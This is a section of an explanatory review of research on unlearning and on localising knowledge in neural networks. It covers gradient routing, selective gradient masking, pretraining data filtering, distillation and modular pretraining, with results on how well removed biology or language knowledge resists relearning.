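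Some of the clearest evidence that a trace survives comes from models that forgot without any unlearning objective. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) used speech recognition models to help understand people who were adopted abroad as young children and can no longer speak their first language. Some of these adults relearn its sounds faster than people who never heard it. The researchers trained the models on one language and then switched abruptly to another. After 4,000 training steps in French, a model that had learned German scored 25.9% on German, about the same as when it received shuffled input instead of speech (25.4%).

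When the researchers retrained the models on German, they reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had learned only French. They also needed 12.8% fewer steps than models that had learned English before French, so little of the advantage came from simply having learned an earlier language. The trace of German was mainly in the first four of the twelve layers that process the sound. Replacing those layers with the ones from a French-only model reduced the advantage more than replacing any others.

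A saving of 14% is real but modest. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports a much larger saving for robot-control models, which relearned forgotten tasks in fewer than 10% of the original training steps. The paper concludes that the models had kept the knowledge. But it compares each model's relearning only with the first time that model learned the task. In between, the model had trained on other tasks, which might have helped. Teaching the task to a model that had trained only on those other tasks would show how much they contributed.

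Of the language model studies, Deeb and Roger's test of invented birthdays comes closest to a fair comparison. Such a comparison matters less for Xiang and colleagues' invented authors than for hazardous biology, because a shift calculated from other authors is unlikely to produce the right details by chance.

For knowledge from pretraining, a fair comparison requires a second model pretrained without the material. Training one takes a lot of compute unless someone has already trained a model on filtered data, so researchers often teach a model invented facts in a short extra round of training and then try to remove those. Deeb and Roger suspect that such training makes only superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. Their results fit this, since the methods that may have removed the invented birthdays left most of the pretrained knowledge recoverable.

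## Can a model be trained so that its knowledge comes apart cleanly?

In ordinary training, any example can change any weight, so developers don't choose where a model stores what it learns. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed a training method that makes a model learn an unwanted subject mainly in a reserved part of the network, which its developers can later delete. This gives an artificial network the kind of division that Caramazza and Shelton thought evolution had given the brain.

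### How gradient routing works

For each example, training computes a gradient, which determines how far and in which direction each weight moves. Gradient routing multiplies parts of the gradient by numbers, usually 0 or 1, that depend on the kind of example. A 0 stops the example from changing certain weights, although the prediction still uses the whole network.

Cloud and colleagues used a network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then redraws them. They let the digits 0 to 4 shape only the first 16 numbers, and the digits 5 to 9 only the last 16. They then trained a second network to redraw every digit from the last 16 numbers alone. It could redraw 5 to 9, but it produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. Leaving digits out of training would not have achieved this, because when a network was trained on only half of the digits, its 32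 numbers still held enough information to redraw the other half.

For language models, the method has three steps. The researchers applied it to a small model and a collection of children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests, trees or woodland.

1. They added extra neurons to some layers.
2. They trained the model on all the stories. On selected words in the forest stories, they reduced or even reversed learning in the original neurons of those layers, so that the extra neurons learned most of the material.
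3. They deleted the extra neurons and briefly retrained the model on the other stories to repair the damage.

Removing knowledge selectively can require retraining the model after the deletion. In a model with 700 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the model's loss by 1.69 on texts about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion alone was not selective. The researchers then retrained the model for 32 steps on ordinary text and for 20 steps on two of the biology texts. This left the loss 0.18 above its original level on biology and only 0.03 above it on ordinary text. The biology figure hardly changed when they left the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation, so the model had lost more than those words.

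### Why unlabelled examples end up in the reserved part

Developers could leave the forest stories out of training if they could label them all, but labels for large text collections are rarely complete, and an ordinary model learns from every example the labels miss. Cloud and colleagues found that gradient routing handles missing labels better. They called this effect absorption and proposed an explanation for it.

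1. The labelled examples create features for the subject in the reserved part.
2. An unlabelled example on the same subject activates those features, so the model already predicts it fairly well.
3. Little error remains for the other weights to correct, so they learn little about the subject.

When the researchers labelled only some of the forest stories, routing removed more knowledge than filtering out the labelled ones, and the knowledge was harder to restore by retraining. But routing also made the model perform worse on the other stories, and its performance dropped further as they routed more text.

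Absorption can also take in more than intended. In another model, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one dimension of the residual stream, but the words most closely aligned with that dimension then included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". Deleting the dimension to remove knowledge of California might therefore also damage the model's knowledge of related places.

### Reserving weights for biology

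Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version, selective gradient masking, in *Beyond Data Filtering*. The earlier method blocked gradients at the neurons' activations, which also disturbed learning in other parts of the network and let unwanted examples change some shared weights. The new method calculates the full gradient, then sets it to zero for every weight that the example must not change.

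| Training example | During prediction | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | The whole network is active | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as wanted | The reserved weights are set to zero | All other weights |
| Unlabelled | The whole network is active | All weights |

The examples labelled as wanted train the rest of the network to work without the reserved part. After training, the developers set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

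Shilov and colleagues tested this by training a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens. In each layer, the researchers reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons for biology. They labelled a random tenth of the other articles as wanted and left the rest unlabelled.

For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another without biology, medicine, chemistry, or earth and environment. They then worked out how much training an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss as each of these models.

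| Equivalent share of ordinary training | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved weights deleted | 1% | 62% | 95% |
| Biology articles left out | 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Biology and related articles left out | 4% | 33% | 115% |

The filtered models score above 100% on general knowledge because the training saved by filtering went to other articles. Deleting the reserved weights removed slightly more biology knowledge than either filter, but it harmed knowledge of medicine, chemistry and environmental science much more than leaving out only the biology articles did. Some of this harm may be unavoidable, since an article on medicine also contains biology.

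The filtered models also provide the comparison that many relearning studies lack, because they approximate a twin that never learned the subject. The researchers retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as the ordinary model. This took 350 steps after deletion, and 325 and 350 steps for the two filtered models. A model that had unlearned biology with RMU needed only 50. By this test, the deletion left about as little trace as never training on the biology articles. (Unlike Adam, the boy with early brain damage, these models could still learn the missing subject.)

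The model with its biology knowledge deleted had slightly less general knowledge than the filtered models, which might have slowed its relearning. Shilov and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same level of general knowledge. The model with the deletion still took about as long to relearn biology as the one trained without biology articles. But its loss on biology fell faster at the start, so some of the knowledge may have been only superficially removed.

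A larger concern is that the model had little biology to forget. Before deletion, it predicted biology no better than an ordinary model 15% of the way through training. It evidently couldn't learn the subject well in the small reserved part, so most of the biology missing after deletion had never been in the model. In a looser version, the researchers reserved more neurons and let biology examples change some shared weights. That model reached the equivalent of 70% of ordinary training in biology before deletion and 12% after it. This version demonstrates removal better, although the removal was less complete.

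To test how well removal works when some labels are wrong, Shilov and colleagues trained smaller models on English and Spanish stories and tried to remove their Spanish. In one test, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Its English was somewhat worse. When 1% of the Spanish was unlabelled, the model's English was about as good as that of a model trained on filtered data, 80% of the way through its training.

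### Does less overlap reduce collateral damage?

Researchers can also use selective gradient masking to test directly whether entanglement makes unlearning harder. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six models that separated biology from other subjects to different degrees. They then applied standard unlearning methods to all six, rather than deleting the reserved weights, and compared the collateral damage.

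Each model had 254 million weights and learned from the same Wikipedia articles, with biology again at about 3.7% of the tokens. The researchers began with ordinary training and switched to masking for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the steps. They then compared the models' final-layer activations on articles from different subjects. On all three statistical measures of separation they used, biology's activations moved further from those of the other subjects as masking increased, with the biggest change between 40% and 60%. Activations for related subjects, such as medicine, also moved away from the rest, but only a quarter to a third as far.

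The three unlearning methods were weighted gradient ascent, weight divergence regularisation and RMU. Weighted gradient ascent adds a retain term to gradient ascent and concentrates on the words that the model predicts most confidently. Weight divergence regularisation trains on the retain set while pushing the weights as far as possible from their original values. None of the three methods used any information about the reserved weights.

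The researchers compared the models when each model's loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which means the typical probability of the correct token had fallen by about a third. The table shows how much more damage there was to the ordinary model than to the most separated ones.

| Unlearning method | Damage to retained subjects | Damage to related subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times as much | About 4 times as much |
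| Weight divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times as much, but error bars overlap | Slightly more, but error bars overlap |
| RMU | About 4 times as much | No clear difference |

The RMU result matters less than its ratio suggests. RMU caused about a hundredth as much damage to retained subjects as weight divergence regularisation did, so there was little damage to prevent. The model with 20% masking also did about as well under RMU as the most separated models, even though its biology knowledge was still heavily entangled.

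Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their new training procedure may have changed other properties of the models besides entanglement. One could be where the knowledge is stored, since masking concentrates biology in a small group of weights. Another could be how much biology the models knew to begin with. The most heavily masked model had the same design as the one that learned biology so poorly for Shilov and colleagues, and a rise of 0.4 in loss may not represent the same amount of forgetting in such a model as in the others. The study also had only one model at each level of masking, so chance differences between training runs could explain some of the pattern.

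The experiment is still better evidence that entanglement causes collateral damage than Li and colleagues' study of overlapping entities, because it used the same forget set, retain set and unlearning methods for every model. Li and colleagues compared requests to forget different things.

### Leaving the subject out

Developers can avoid the problem of shared weights by never training on the unwanted material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this for hazardous biology in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), using models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in the final stage. A weaker filter used a classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the final stage and put some back. The filtering took less than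 1% of the computing power used for training.

The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests unrelated to biology. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of text related to hazardous biology, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Retraining on ordinary text did not bring the knowledge back, although it quickly undid one of those safeguards.

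O'Brien and colleagues also found a weakness in WMDP, the set of multiple-choice questions that many unlearning studies use. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on its biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In studies that use the full set, a score somewhat above 25% may not mean that the model still knows any biology.

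Filtering also removes harmless documents from the training data. According to Shilov and colleagues, when O'Brien's classifier was set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A developer who has already trained a model must also train a new one from scratch to use filtering. And a filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models did well on questions when given a scientific abstract containing the answer.

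### Copying the model into new weights

Distillation trains a new model, the student, to imitate the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. This makes it possible to start with fresh weights without labelling all the training data. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first tested whether imitation could remove knowledge from a model that already had it.

Researchers trained one model on English and Korean and a second on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model in both languages until their outputs were almost indistinguishable. When both were retrained on Korean, the bilingual model still learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to imitate the English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. The researchers found the same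 pattern in models that had to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

So an unlearning objective can leave a trace of the knowledge even if it makes a model answer exactly like one retrained without it. The two students gave nearly the same outputs but differed in the weights they started from.

In practice, a developer does not have the twin, so Lee and colleagues used a model that had undergone ordinary unlearning as the teacher. Students that started from random weights relearned the unwanted skill much more slowly than their teachers, and some relearned it almost as slowly as the twin. The unlearning step needed labels for less than 0.01% of the training data. But the result depends on the teacher. After RMU, the teacher got only 62% of addition and subtraction problems right, and its student resisted relearning less well than the others.

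Training a student from scratch takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also tried starting from a damaged copy of the teacher. They shrank all its weights, added random noise and trained the copy to imitate the undamaged teacher. Greater damage made the unwanted skill harder to relearn but took longer to repair. At the strongest settings, the skill was as hard to relearn as it was for a model trained on perfectly filtered data, and the method used 60% to 80% of the compute.

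The results were weaker for Gemma 2, an existing model with about 2 billion weights. A milder version of the method made hazardous knowledge harder to relearn but lowered the general knowledge score by an average of 4.88%. Lee and colleagues suspect they used too little text to repair the model, since it was only 0.015% of the amount used in its original training.

### When subjects share concepts

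Biology and medicine share concepts such as infection and the cell. If a model stores such a concept only in the part reserved for biology, deleting that part will damage its knowledge of medicine. If the rest of the network stores it, some knowledge of biology will remain after the deletion. The model could learn the concept in both places, but that would use more of its capacity and training.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues measured this trade-off in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). They gave each of several subjects its own small module alongside a shared core. Training examples from a subject always changed its module, and changed the core with a probability the researchers could set. The table shows the results at the two extremes for models trained on children's stories, where the subjects were topics such as alien encounters. The figures are again equivalent shares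 of ordinary training.

| | Subjects never change the core | Subjects always change the core |
|---|---|---|
| Other stories | 90% | 97% |
| Subjects whose modules are kept | 88% | 104% |
| Subjects whose modules are deleted | 69% | 89% |
| Deleted subjects after brief retraining | 78% | 97% |

Sharing improved everything the researchers wanted to keep, but brief retraining then restored almost all of what they had deleted. They used an intermediate setting for their main tests.

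Even models trained without the stories on a topic were still fairly good at it, reaching 78%, because stories about other topics teach most of the same language. Pushing the score much lower would require removing knowledge that the models also need for the other stories. Roland and colleagues accept that clean separation may be impossible by any method when wanted and unwanted abilities overlap heavily.

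### Would this work in large models?

The results so far are encouraging but cover a limited range of model sizes. In Shilov and colleagues' bilingual experiment, less unlabelled Spanish leaked into the rest of the network as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. Roland and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. At every size, deleting a module had much the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data, and larger models lost more of their knowledge of the deleted subjects.

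They suggest that a small model improves on any subject mostly by learning general language, which it also learns from all its other training text. A larger model learns more that is specific to the subject, so deletion removes more. This may also be why the small models trained on stories retained so much of the deleted topics.

The evidence is weakest for the largest models. Roland and colleagues trained only one model with modules at each of the two largest sizes, and the largest did unexpectedly well on virology when they kept the virology module. They also did not test whether the separation remains after the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) used gradient routing in models with up to 32 billion weights. But it trained only small added modules, kept the original weights fixed, and targeted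 unwanted behaviour, so it does not show that the method can separate what a large model learns in pretraining.

Most of these experiments separated whole subjects or languages. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) tried to isolate many individual facts, each in its own sparse set of weights, but at only one model size. Boglioni and colleagues used masks to confine groups of invented profiles to chosen weights. All these methods require developers to decide before or during training what they may later want to remove. If nobody reserved weights for Joan Pettifer's heron, a developer asked to delete it would still have to use unlearning, distillation or retraining.
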